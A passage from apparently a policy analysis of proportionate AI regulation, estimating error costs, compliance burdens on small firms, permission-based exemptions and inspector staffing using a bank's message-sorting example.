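If a regulator made the bank use the small model for sorting, the bank would misfile more messages, even though that model is sufficient. At the tested rates, the small model would misfile about 14,000 messages a year instead of 7,000. If staff need two minutes to redirect each one, the extra errors would take about 230 hours a year. But the frontier model would read only the 400,000 messages that need a reply, instead of all one million. Attackers would have fewer chances to reach it with hidden instructions, though it would still be part of the system. A regulator could reasonably decide that the change isn't worth ordering.

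Moving the replies to the mid-sized model would be much more harmful, raising serious errors from about 1,100 a year to 3,600. The bank's standard rules out this move, but a capability ceiling set too low would require it.

Small firms would pay the most per message. If a file takes \$20,000 of work, it costs the bank 2 cents per message. A shop with 5,000 messages a year would pay \$4 per message, probably more than the model costs. The EPA estimates that its proposal would save 2,257 small companies an average of \$87,400 each over ten years. That figure covers every change in the proposal, not just those to safer-alternatives duties, but it gives some idea of what such obligations cost small firms.

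The regulator could base exemptions on an AI system's permissions rather than the firm's size, because a small firm can still give a powerful model access to something dangerous. The chemical rules use a similar threshold, based on how much of a hazardous substance a plant holds. A shop whose assistant only drafts replies for staff to approve might need no file. The vendor of a finished product could also test it once for all its customers, if their mail is similar enough.

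The regulator would need skilled staff. Coglianese and Crum stress that regulators of general-purpose AI will need more money, talent and sustained attention than most regulators. Spot checks in particular require engineers who can get good results from weak models. An inspector who writes poor prompts will see the weaker model fail and wrongly conclude that the bank needed the stronger one.

As a rough illustration, inspecting 2,000 firms once every four years means 500 inspections a year. If each takes one engineer two weeks, the agency needs about 22 engineers working full-time on inspections. With five, it could inspect only about 460 firms in four years, so it would do best to start with those whose systems can move money or change records without a person's approval.
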